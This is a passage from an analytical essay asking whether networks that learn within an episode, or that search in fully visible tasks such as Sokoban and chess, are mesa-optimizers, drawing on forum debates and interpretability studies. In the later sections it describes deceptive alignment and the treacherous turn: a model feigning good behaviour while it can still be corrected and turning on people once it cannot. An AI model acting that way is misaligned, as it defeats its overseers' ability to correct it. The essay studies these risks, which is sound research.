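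Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks also worked like an ideal agent internally. An ideal agent for the two-lever game only has to remember four numbers, the successes and failures of each lever. Each new outcome changes one of these numbers, and together they determine the next choice. The researchers fed the same history to an ideal agent and a trained network, and looked for a mapping φ that translates the state of one into that of the other. If the translated states keep matching as new outcomes arrive, and produce the same outputs, one system can simulate the other.

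Mikulik and colleagues found good translations between the states in almost all cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the states often matched no better after training than before. They suspect that even an untrained recurrent network retains scrambled information about its past inputs, and that a flexible enough translation can recover the counts from it. The close match in behaviour is more convincing. It is consistent with a network that keeps counts and responds to them, which need not involve comparing possible plans.

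Alver and Precup's comparison has a similar limit. Their results fit the idea that the activations act as a belief state, but each of their two environments had only two tasks, and the first attempt revealed which one the agent faced. Any agent that solved them had to remember at least which task it was. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a network represents a belief that is still uncertain.

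An ideal agent in this sense is ideal only for the tasks it was trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were. The paper changes the training so that agents respond differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Ordinary training on hidden tasks therefore produces agents that learn, but doesn't by itself make them cautious in unfamiliar situations.

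The most recent of these studies, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines agents after they have adapted. The researchers ran the maze experiment without a reward input and also trained agents on several Procgen games. Each agent made repeated attempts at the same maze or level and kept its activations between attempts. Once it had found a good route, its activations settled into a loop that repeated with every attempt. This happened with three types of network and two training methods.

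The loops were mostly stable. When Li and colleagues disturbed the activations, the activations usually returned to the same loop, although recovery took much longer in two games with many moving opponents or prey. To test whether repeated observations alone could explain the loops, Li and colleagues replayed the observations from one route to a network from 100,000 random starting activations. Some of the loops that formed produced the actions that would lead to those same observations, but most produced the wrong actions and could not have kept the agent on the route.

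Li and colleagues also tested whether the activations carry what the agent has learned. They gave agents activations taken from the loop of an adapted agent, but kept only the part most closely related to behaviour and randomized the rest. These agents typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. The advantage disappeared when they randomized only the behaviour-related part and kept everything else. What an agent learns during an episode can therefore be stored in a small part of its memory, and it may be possible to erase it without changing the weights.

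One would expect a stable loop from an agent that has finished learning and is now following a routine. Li and colleagues leave open how the activations reach that loop from the start of the episode. If a network were searching for a good route, it would have to compare options during this earlier stage.

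## Whether learning during an episode counts as inner optimization

The experiments show that networks can learn while their weights stay fixed. Premise 4 is the further claim that this learning is the inner optimization to fear. In 2020, Wang and Kurth-Nelson's neuroscience study set off a dispute about that claim on an online forum for AI alignment research.

### The 2020 dispute

Adam Scholl summarised the study for the forum, along with an interview with Matthew Botvinick, whose group at DeepMind ran the study. In the interview, Botvinick described one learning algorithm giving rise to another. Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization. He also saw it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards mesa-optimizers, because the researchers had not set out to produce an inner learner and the three conditions they named are common. A year earlier, Hubinger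 and colleagues had written that research of this type, including the two 2016 papers on lever games and mazes, seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work in machine learning.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts the result, because any good policy for a hidden task has to respond to what has happened so far in the episode. Shah accepted calling this learning and agreed that it happens in the activations, but objected to readers becoming much more worried about mesa-optimization because of a result they should have expected.

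Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a trained network searches internally. If all networks that search learn to play the lever game, and 95% of networks that don't search learn it too, then a network's success raises that chance only to 20.8%. In a harder game that only 10% of the networks without search could learn, success would raise it to 71%. The games in the study are closer to the first case, because simple rules do well in them. One participant suggested such a rule for the picture game: nine times in ten, choose the picture that earned the most over the last ten trials, and otherwise choose at random.

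Scholl answered that the result had apparently surprised the researchers. Most were neuroscientists by training, but all except one had published on machine learning before, so ignorance of the basics seemed an unlikely explanation. The *RL²* paper described its network in similar terms. Scholl also worried that such a sharp response would discourage people from reporting cases where a leading laboratory described something that sounded like mesa-optimization.

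Shah conceded that the researchers' surprise counted against the claim that the result was obvious. But Shah pointed out that the *RL²* paper presents a method the researchers had made to work and does not call the outcome surprising, and that the DeepMind study addressed neuroscientists, to whom the result may well have been new. Scholl answers the charge that everyone should have known the result well, but the answer doesn't support premise 4, because the researchers' surprise is evidence about what they expected, not about whether the network searches.

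Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah's main point that the result was neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure, which the definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on. But Hubinger gave a reason why some tasks require the model to do its own learning. The base optimizer can adjust the weights only after the agent has acted and received a reward, which is too late if the agent must learn something before it can act well.

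Another participant objected that training can update the weights after every step, so gradient descent could in principle make any lasting change that memory makes. On this view, memory has an advantage because gradient descent is bad at keeping track of events within an episode. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, whereas one failed pull in the two-lever game should move the belief from (½, ½) to (0, 1). Hubinger gave language modelling as an example of a task where a model must learn before it responds, since it has to work out from a text what the writer is trying to do. The other participant agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but did not agree that it required an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

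Both explanations support premise 1, but neither implies that an agent that learns this way compares plans or has its own objective.

### Search and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) proposed dividing optimizers into selection processes and control processes. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, can try any of its options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice counts. A control process follows a single path and can't take back a step. The main example is a heat-seeking missile. By this account, the lever game is a control problem because every pull counts towards the score, even though the same levers are available each time.

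The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use covers only selection. A thermostat explicitly represents an objective, its target temperature, but it isn't an optimizer in their sense because it never compares options. A guided missile may even use a simple model of the world to track its target, but the definition also excludes it if it calculates its course from a formula. A chess program is a controller with a search inside it. Each move in a real game is final, but the definition includes the program because it examines many possible moves before making one. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before they have this kind of internal search.

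An agent's behaviour may not reveal whether it searches, even when it plays perfectly. Suppose two pulls remain. One lever gives 1 point with a known probability of 0.55. The other lever's probability is uncertain and could equally well be anything between 0 and 1. If the player tries the uncertain lever, its estimate of that lever's probability rises from ½ to ⅔ after a success and falls to ⅓ after a failure. The best plans for each first move are worth:

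Known lever first: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

Uncertain lever first: ½ + ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

The second plan gives up 0.05 points on the first pull to learn more about the uncertain lever. A player that works this out before each pull, by following every possible outcome to the end, is searching among plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. But someone could do the calculation once and write down which lever to pull after every possible history. A player that only looks up the answer would make the same choices without searching because, as with the bottle cap, someone else did the optimizing in advance.

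The ideal lever players in the study by Mikulik and colleagues are closer to the second design. At each step they choose the lever with the higher Gittins index, and the researchers computed the indices beforehand. A trained network that matches such a player perfectly could therefore be using stored answers. The internal comparison found one difference, in record-keeping and not in planning. The networks seemed to store more than they needed. For example, an ideal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter, but a network may be in two different states.

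The table applies the definitions to these cases and adds the main fear that each one supports.

| System | Learns during the episode? | Searches among options? | Represents an objective? | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | It steadily pushes towards a wrong target |
| Agent that switches levers after a failure | Yes | No | No | Its behaviour changes after an audit |
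| Ideal lever player with stored answers | Yes | No | No | Its behaviour changes in ways that are harder to foresee |
| Ideal lever player that calculates ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | It finds a harmful plan that nobody foresaw |
| Tree search on a fully visible board | No | Yes | Yes | It finds a harmful plan that nobody foresaw |

A model can learn without searching, or search without learning, so premise 4 is false as a claim about mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense. That sense is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the term for a model that searches for good answers, for example by planning, instead of memorising them, and suggests that such a model might arise because its inputs vary widely.

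A defender of premise 4 could reply that the 2019 definition is too narrow. *Selection vs Control* gives this reply some support, since a controller might push powerfully towards the wrong outcome without searching. But the danger would be different. Demski doubts that a controller without search would plan a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well while people can still correct it and turns against them once they can't. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident.

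Scholl joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that under a definition that broad, any generally intelligent policy that reinforcement learning produces is a mesa-optimizer, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. No experiment could then raise or lower the chance that such a policy is a mesa-optimizer. A designer who wanted to avoid mesa-optimizers in this sense would have to give up general intelligence, a much larger sacrifice than the proposal to reveal tasks suggests. Another participant wanted to speak of competent policies and ask separately whether a given policy searches, learns, does both or does neither, which seems the clearest way to discuss the evidence.

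### Learning a task or recognising it

Demski at first called the study significant evidence for mesa-optimization, but later called it a small amount of evidence. Demski also asked whether the networks were really learning, and used the example of a program that predicts the weather to show why this is hard to decide.

Suppose rain always comes in spells of exactly two days, so the program predicts a second rainy day after the first. It learned this fixed rule in training, and nobody would say that it learns anything new when it rains. Now suppose spells vary in length and rain is more likely after a rainy day. Seeing one rainy day then improves the program's forecast for the next day, which looks a little like learning from one example. If rain also becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the forecasts keep improving as the program sees more rainy days, although its weights stay fixed.

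Finally, suppose that the patterns drift. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long wet spells are about to end, and sometimes the weather repeats a cycle of rain, rain, sun. To predict well, the program has to work out which pattern currently applies, so it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. Yet each step only made it a better model of the weather, without giving it an objective of its own.

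A numerical example shows how hard it is to decide whether learning during an episode counts as inner optimization. Suppose the chance of rain stays the same throughout an episode, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After k rainy days out of n, the best forecast for the next day is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the first three days are rainy, the forecast rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5. One program could store a separate forecast for every possible history, and another could count the days and apply the formula. Their forecasts would be identical, but the first program would need to store over a million forecasts to cover every 20-day history, while the second would only need to keep two counts.

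Demski suggests that at some level of complexity, a general way of adapting becomes easier to learn than all the particular patterns, and that this might count as mesa-optimization. The counting program is far from general. If the weather repeated a cycle of rain, rain, sun, its forecast would settle at about a 2/3 chance of rain every day, and it would never learn the cycle.

The more modest ability is sometimes called task location, which means recognising which of many familiar tasks one is facing. The example in the debate was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do sums after seeing a few solved ones. It had probably learned arithmetic in training and used the examples only to recognise that the text was about arithmetic. Demski thought the distinction between locating a task and learning one was meaningful but blurred, and did not know which the trained lever players were doing.

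In a contextual decision process, an ideal agent updates its belief state by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability among the tasks in C and never adds a new one, so the agent only locates its task. The agent that switches levers after a failure locates one of two tasks, and an ideal *Alchemy* player locates one of 167,424. This suggests that apparent learning from scratch is location within a very large family of tasks. It fits Shah's view that the difference between locating a task and learning from scratch is one of degree, like that between warm and hot water, and that even human reasoning might count as a very good conditional model.

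If so, a designer who mainly fears general inner learners could keep the family of hidden tasks small, which is easier than revealing every task. The agent would then have little to do except tell a few known tasks apart. This approach, task restriction, would make the agent somewhat less broadly capable, but the designer would not have to find a way to display the friction of every floor. Revealing the tasks is more thorough in one respect, because it also removes the reward for identifying them.

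General inner learners seem more worrying than lever-switching rules. Demski argued that a learner that can cope with new situations can also behave in clever ways nobody anticipated. Demski also suggested one way it could acquire its own goal. If the training reward is rare, a network might learn an internal reward that gives faster feedback, then learn from that during the episode. This is a conjecture, but it shifts the question from how an agent adapts to what it is trying to achieve.

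### Goals that arrive at run time

In-context goal pursuit means acting towards a goal that the model gets from its inputs at run time rather than one fixed in its weights. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 locations, and its destination changes each episode. In the hidden version, the robot receives a reward only when it reaches the right place, then returns to its starting point and has to make the delivery again. In the revealed version, a screen shows the destination throughout the episode.

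In the hidden version, the robot has to find the destination g, remember it and travel there. In the revealed version, it reads g from the screen and only has to travel there. In both versions, a good policy needs a component π(s, g) that gives the right move for any position s and destination g, so revealing the task doesn't remove the need for this component.

The component could be quite elaborate. A list of the right move for every position and destination would have a million entries (1,000 × 1,000), though 1,000 would be enough if the destination never changed. A general route-finding method that takes any destination as input would be far shorter than the million-entry list. The pressure to learn such a method therefore comes from the variety of goals, and displaying the goal does not reduce it. Fixing the destination would reduce it, but that is again a form of task restriction.

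*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) explains why a network that searches might store its goal separately. A general search algorithm must receive its target as an input rather than have it built in. For example, the standard route-finding algorithm A* takes the destination's coordinates and uses an estimate of the remaining distance to guide its search. The paper argues that even a system with only one final target could benefit from being able to change what it searches for, because it could then break the problem into parts and search for a solution to each. A traveller planning a long journey, for instance, first has to book a flight and get to the airport.

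This is theory, and NicholasKees and janus are unsure whether it describes real networks, which may instead rely on many rules of thumb. They also warn that a search may be hard to recognise. People often look for constraints rather than list possible solutions, as when a chess player looks for the threats that any good plan must deal with. So a network may be searching even if a researcher finds no list of candidate plans inside it.

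An agent can also take its goal from its inputs without searching, as the agent that pulls the lit lever does, or a thermostat when someone turns the dial. The risk in these simple cases is that something sets the wrong goal. That mistake is more serious if the agent can also search, because it would use all its planning skill to pursue the wrong goal.

Revealing the task helps with one part of this problem. When the agent has to infer its goal, a few lucky rewards may convince it that the wrong lever is better, and the designer can't easily see what it has concluded. When the goal is on a screen, the designer can read and change it, but anyone else who controls the screen can change it too. A robot may also misread a smudged label and travel competently to the wrong room without having learned anything during the episode.

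Hubinger and colleagues describe a desirable form of this arrangement called corrigible alignment, in which the model's objective points to information about the base objective instead of containing a full copy of it. Training that favours short descriptions might select such a model, because it can look up part of its objective in its surroundings and so has less to store. However, they note that the same advantage would apply to a deceptively aligned model, which does what training rewards only so that training will not change its own, different goal.

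Deception of this sort is probably the most serious fear about mesa-optimizers, and learning during an episode is not enough to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the model must understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. An agent that switches levers after a failure and loses its memory when the episode ends meets none of these conditions.

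A more capable model could meet the second condition through what it learns at run time. Their example is a model that forecasts technology stocks and receives data on current AI systems. It might work out from that data how it was trained. They therefore suggest that programmers may want to limit a mesa-optimizer's access to information about the base objective. Showing an agent exactly how its reward works gives it that information. This is harmless in a lever game, but with a model that can reason about its own training, a precaution against learned inner optimization could contribute to another danger.

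The designer could instead show such a model the task's rules but withhold the exact reward. That would make the task hidden again by the definitions used here, and training would once more reward the model for finding out the reward.

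## Learned search in tasks that are fully visible

A beginner who has memorised the rules of chess will still lose to an expert who sees the same board. An agent that knows the rules and the goal may still have to work out where its moves lead before it can decide what to do. Training could therefore reward search even when nothing is hidden. If it does, premise 4 fails a second time, because that premise assumes that no other route to a mesa-optimizer matters much.

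A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, proposed a game that isolates this reward. The player starts with a random string of characters and has ten turns. On each turn, the player adds A or B to the end of the string, and a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 turns the result into a new string. The player wins if the final string, in binary, begins with a 1.

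Nothing in this game is hidden or random, but the function's outputs follow no usable pattern, so each possible ending is in effect a coin toss. A player who cannot calculate ahead wins half the time. A player who works out both options on the last turn loses only if both are bad, and so wins 1 − (½)² = 75% of games. Looking two turns ahead covers four possible endings and wins 94% of games, and looking three turns ahead wins 99.6%. Remembering earlier turns does not help, and because the game is already fully visible, the designer cannot reduce the advantage of looking ahead by revealing more.

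A neural network would probably never learn to compute SHA-256, so the game shows only what a visible task can reward. To find evidence of what training produces, researchers have examined the internals of networks that play Sokoban and chess.

### Sokoban and an agent with no built-in planner

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The board shows every wall, box and target, and a given move always has the same effect. Each level is therefore a revealed task, and since the state is visible too, Sokoban meets the requirements of even the cautious version of the proposal.

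Sokoban is still a hard game. Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves every level quickly as the boards get larger.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent that plays Sokoban. Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019. The board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent's memory has the same layout, with three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

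The agent learned by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It trained on 250 million transitions (single steps of play) from a collection of 900,000 levels. It received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, 10 points for finishing the level and a small penalty for each step. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

An agent with good habits might achieve that score without planning. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

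### Finding the plans

Bush and colleagues used linear probes to look for plans. These simple classifiers predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

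They scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a probe finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the box probes scored 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the direction, and the movement probes scored 0.82 or 0.83. Probes that used the visible contents of the square instead of the activations scored 0 for three of the four directions and no more than 0.31 for the other.

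That comparison favors the activations, because a single square of the visible board shows little about the rest. In a fairer comparison, where each probe gets a block of nine squares, the box probes scored 0.93 or 0.94 from the activations and between 0.40 and 0.42 from the visible board. The network therefore stores information about where the boxes will go that a simple probe cannot get from the nearby squares.

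This information is represented as routes on a map rather than a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues used probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, the probes did only a little better than ones that used the board.

Accurate predictions don't show that the agent evaluates its plans, since an agent acting from habit can be predictable too. To look for evaluation, Bush and colleagues followed the decoded routes from one memory update to the next. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few updates, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the problem. In other levels, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

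The agent extended its planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, working on several at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which suits Sokoban well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. When they added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the agent found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in only some levels.

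These are selected examples, many from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. The experiments on thinking time are more systematic. Bush and colleagues built levels where the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. They then made the agent stand still for up to five steps before it could move. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14. This fits a search that works back from the far end of the corridor, and it is hard to explain with fixed habits because the board doesn't change during the wait.

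### Changing the plans

If the agent acts on these plans, changing a plan should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They then used the patterns the probes had learned to alter the agent's activations, so that its memory marked the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as part of the plan. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

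| Altered layer | Agent takes long path | Same, random patterns | Box takes long route | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns worked better than random patterns in every layer, although results for the random patterns varied widely. The agent could never solve a further set of levels without thinking time, but similar changes let it solve many of them immediately. Inserting part of the right plan therefore had much the same effect as giving the agent time to find it.

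The extra steps help because this agent's memory carries a half-finished plan forward. Removing the memory would prevent learning during an episode but may not prevent search. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, which processes each board in a single pass through 24 blocks of layers. Probes of this network improved over the first ten or so blocks, and the decoded routes grew from block to block much as they had grown over time in the DRC agent. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they show, the network had not found a working plan by the tenth block.

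### How the Sokoban network searches

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered another DRC network of the same design and described much of its planning procedure. They could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without probes. Each of the 96 channels holds one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

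The network starts routes next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each route one square at a time in the channel's direction, and weaker connections let a route turn a corner. These weights encode where an object ends up after a move, so they are part of a model of the game, although the training method didn't require one. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

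Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the route channels carried over from one update to the next, which reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. They also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

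The Sokoban network provides much stronger evidence of search than the lever games do. It builds candidate routes, drops the ones that fail and chooses between the rest, whereas an agent can win the lever games by keeping counts.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess tests whether this happens outside small grid puzzles. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network plays strongly even without that search, though it has no memory and reads the board in a single pass through 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves within that pass.

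The researchers used puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead. They changed a small detail of each position, such as adding a piece, so that the network no longer preferred the right move. Then they copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original one and measured how much this lowered the network's preference for the right move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player would land on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Cutting a single connection from that square back to the square of the first move also had a large effect, and a probe could predict the later move from the activations.

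Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also considers more than one line of play, though how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the chess network learned to imitate the results of a search. Its training games came from the full program, and it learned to predict which moves the tree search would examine most. It is therefore less surprising that some look-ahead formed inside the network. The Sokoban agent learned only from its reward, so it is the better evidence that a visible task can produce search even when the agent has no search results to imitate.

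Search inside a network does not necessarily determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network favored after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. Most of these puzzles call for a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still worked normally in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract a preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

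An auditor who judged this network by its moves would underestimate its ability to look ahead. Its preference for safe play happens to limit its search, but a modest internal change removes most of that limit. Conversely, an agent that normally follows harmless habits could fall back on search in unusual situations.

### Why variety rewards search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training will produce a system that does its own optimizing. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. The base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization, where P is roughly proportional to the length of training. The environment consists of N instances, each needing a completely different policy.

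Training can spend its bits on preparing good responses in advance, but it has to divide them among all N instances. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on producing a model that does x bits of optimizing for itself at run time. The model can apply all x bits to whichever instance it faces. Training then selects the amount of run-time optimization that gives the highest total per instance:

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x

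Here argmax means the value of x that makes the expression largest. Training can't use more than is available, so P − f(x) can't be negative.

Suppose P = 100,000 and f(x) = 10x². The expression is largest where its slope, 1 − 20x/N, is zero, which gives x* = N/20.

| Instances (N) | Best run-time optimization (x*) | Total bits per instance with x = 0 | Total bits per instance with x* |
|---|---|---|---|
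| 20 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

With 20 instances, training can prepare for each one so thoroughly that run-time search adds only half a bit. With 1,000 instances, search adds 25 bits to the 100 that preparation alone would provide. With 2,000, it is best to use the whole training budget to build the searcher.

N is the number of instances that need different policies, whether or not the agent can see which one it is in. A thousand mazes with marked exits still need a thousand different routes, so revealing the exits leaves N at 1,000 and x* at 50. Restricting training to 20 of the mazes lowers x* to 1. If the model is roughly right, a designer who wants to avoid learned search should restrict the range of tasks, because revealing them has no effect.

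Revealing tasks could even make learned search more likely. In the forum discussion, one reader pointed out that search works well in new situations only if the agent can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches effectively because it has the exact rules of the game. A revealed task gives the agent much of this information, which it would have to discover for itself in a hidden task. Revealing the rules might therefore make a useful searcher easier to produce. If it halved f(x) in the example to 5x², then x* for 1,000 instances would rise from 50 to 100. This is a conjecture, and no experiment seems to have compared how much search forms in hidden and revealed versions of the same task.

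The model's assumptions are also open to question. It treats the difficulty of producing a searcher as independent of N, on the grounds that optimization is much the same procedure everywhere. A reader objected that practical optimizers depend on knowledge of their field, and one of the paper's authors replied that the difficulty only has to be relatively independent of N. The Sokoban results give the objection some support, because the network learned a kind of search that fits Sokoban particularly well. Different levels also don't need completely different policies, since pushing a box into an empty corner is always a bad idea, so the effective N for the Sokoban agent must be far below 900,000.

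The same reader doubted that variety makes search necessary. With enough capacity and training, a network might play chess well using a very large set of rules of thumb. The forgotten puzzles suggest that Leela's network combines such rules with search. This weakens any claim that visible tasks must produce search, but premise 4 fails if they produce it even sometimes, as they have in Sokoban.

### What an agent with many goals must know

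According to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions, whatever its design or training.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state, receives its goal as an input and doesn't randomize its actions. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n stages, where n is more than 1, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

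Under these assumptions, anyone who knows how the agent acts for each goal can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of the estimate P̂ is limited by:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action succeeds half the time and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 stages, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.24. With 101 stages, it is at most about 0.07. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it cannot achieve together. A competent agent picks the goal with the better chance of success, so its choices reveal the probabilities.

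The theorem already assumes that the agent sees both the state and its goal, so showing it these things doesn't remove the need for a world model. Limiting the agent's goals can remove that need. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

The theorem does not cover the Sokoban agent, because a box in a corner can never come out and the agent has only one kind of goal. It also does not prove that agents search, since it applies to an agent that only looks up stored answers too. A planner needs both a world model and a procedure that uses it to compare options.

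### Whether a visible goal makes a planner safer

A defender of fully revealed tasks could accept that they produce planners but argue that these planners are less worrying because they don't have to infer their goal. In Sokoban, the board shows where the boxes should go. If the designer moves a target, the agent plans for the new location, and an observer can compare its plan with the board.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the board, like the marked maze, doesn't show what earns the reward. In training, the agent could have learned a goal slightly different from the rewarded one, as some maze agents did.

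The probes leave this question largely open. They decode where the agent will go and where the boxes will end up, but not the criterion the network used to choose that plan. They can also mislead about causes, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Directly changing the route channels redirected the agent's own movements in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when the changes were made using a probe.

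In other experiments, Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no agent. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although nobody could carry them out or earn a reward. In some of these levels, the routes later disappeared. This suggests that the search's standard is whether a route connects a box to a target, regardless of whether the route would achieve anything.

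Taufeeque and colleagues found a more precise difference. The training reward penalizes every step, so shorter routes are worth more. The values in the network's route channels don't reflect length at all. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route finishes growing first. Although the first route to connect was nearly always the shortest in training, the researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it arose in a task where the whole board was visible.

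Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from these results that mesa-optimizers which act as agents now exist. The evidence for search is strong, but there is weaker evidence for an explicitly represented objective, which the 2019 definition also requires. The values in the route channels act both as the plan and as a rough score for it, and the preference for short routes exists only in the speed at which routes grow. On a strict reading of the definition, the network has no separate objective that it uses, though the positive values that spread from the targets are enough on a looser reading.

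Either reading gives a designer reason to worry, because the network searches effectively by a standard that nobody wrote down and that differs from the reward. Researchers had to study a small network's weights in detail to identify that standard, and seeing the whole board helped them little. In Sokoban, the worst this search can do is push a box to the wrong square.

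## Adapting to conditions not met in training

A robot that learned to walk in a simulator that told it the floor's friction will eventually have to walk on a floor whose friction it isn't told. Premise 5 is that drawbacks of this kind are bearable. The first is lost competence. An agent trained only on revealed tasks may fail in conditions that its training did not cover, like the agent that keeps following a light after someone has wired it backwards. People can usually see such failures, but they can't usually see when an agent is competently pursuing a wrong goal.

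A task that was revealed in training can become hidden in use because the information is missing, as with the friction of a real floor, or because the agent has not learned to read information that is still there. The second case is easier to overlook because the designer has done everything the proposal asks for.

### A map the agent cannot read

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must feed the otters. In each zoo, the robot sees a hand-drawn map that shows exactly which enclosure holds them. It can read the map and go straight there, or walk around and look through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo.

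The robot trains in a limited number of zoos, so it can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. Training then favours reading the map over looking through windows. But if the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows in a new zoo, and training gave it no incentive to learn that.

The zoo is a revealed task by the definition used here, because a function g turns the first observation into the context. But the definition only requires that g exists, and the robot has to learn it from examples. Many functions match g on every training map but differ from it on new ones. So in an unfamiliar zoo, the otters' location is partly hidden from the robot even though the map shows it. Gathering information, which has no value to an agent that can read a revealed task, becomes valuable again.

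Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the obstacle is the agent's own lack of knowledge. Let D be everything the agent experienced in training, and let M be one possible account of how the environment works in every context, including those the agent has never seen. P(M | D) is the probability that M is correct, given D. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing an M from this distribution. M then stays fixed, and the agent sees the ordinary state s but not M. A policy π scores

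J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

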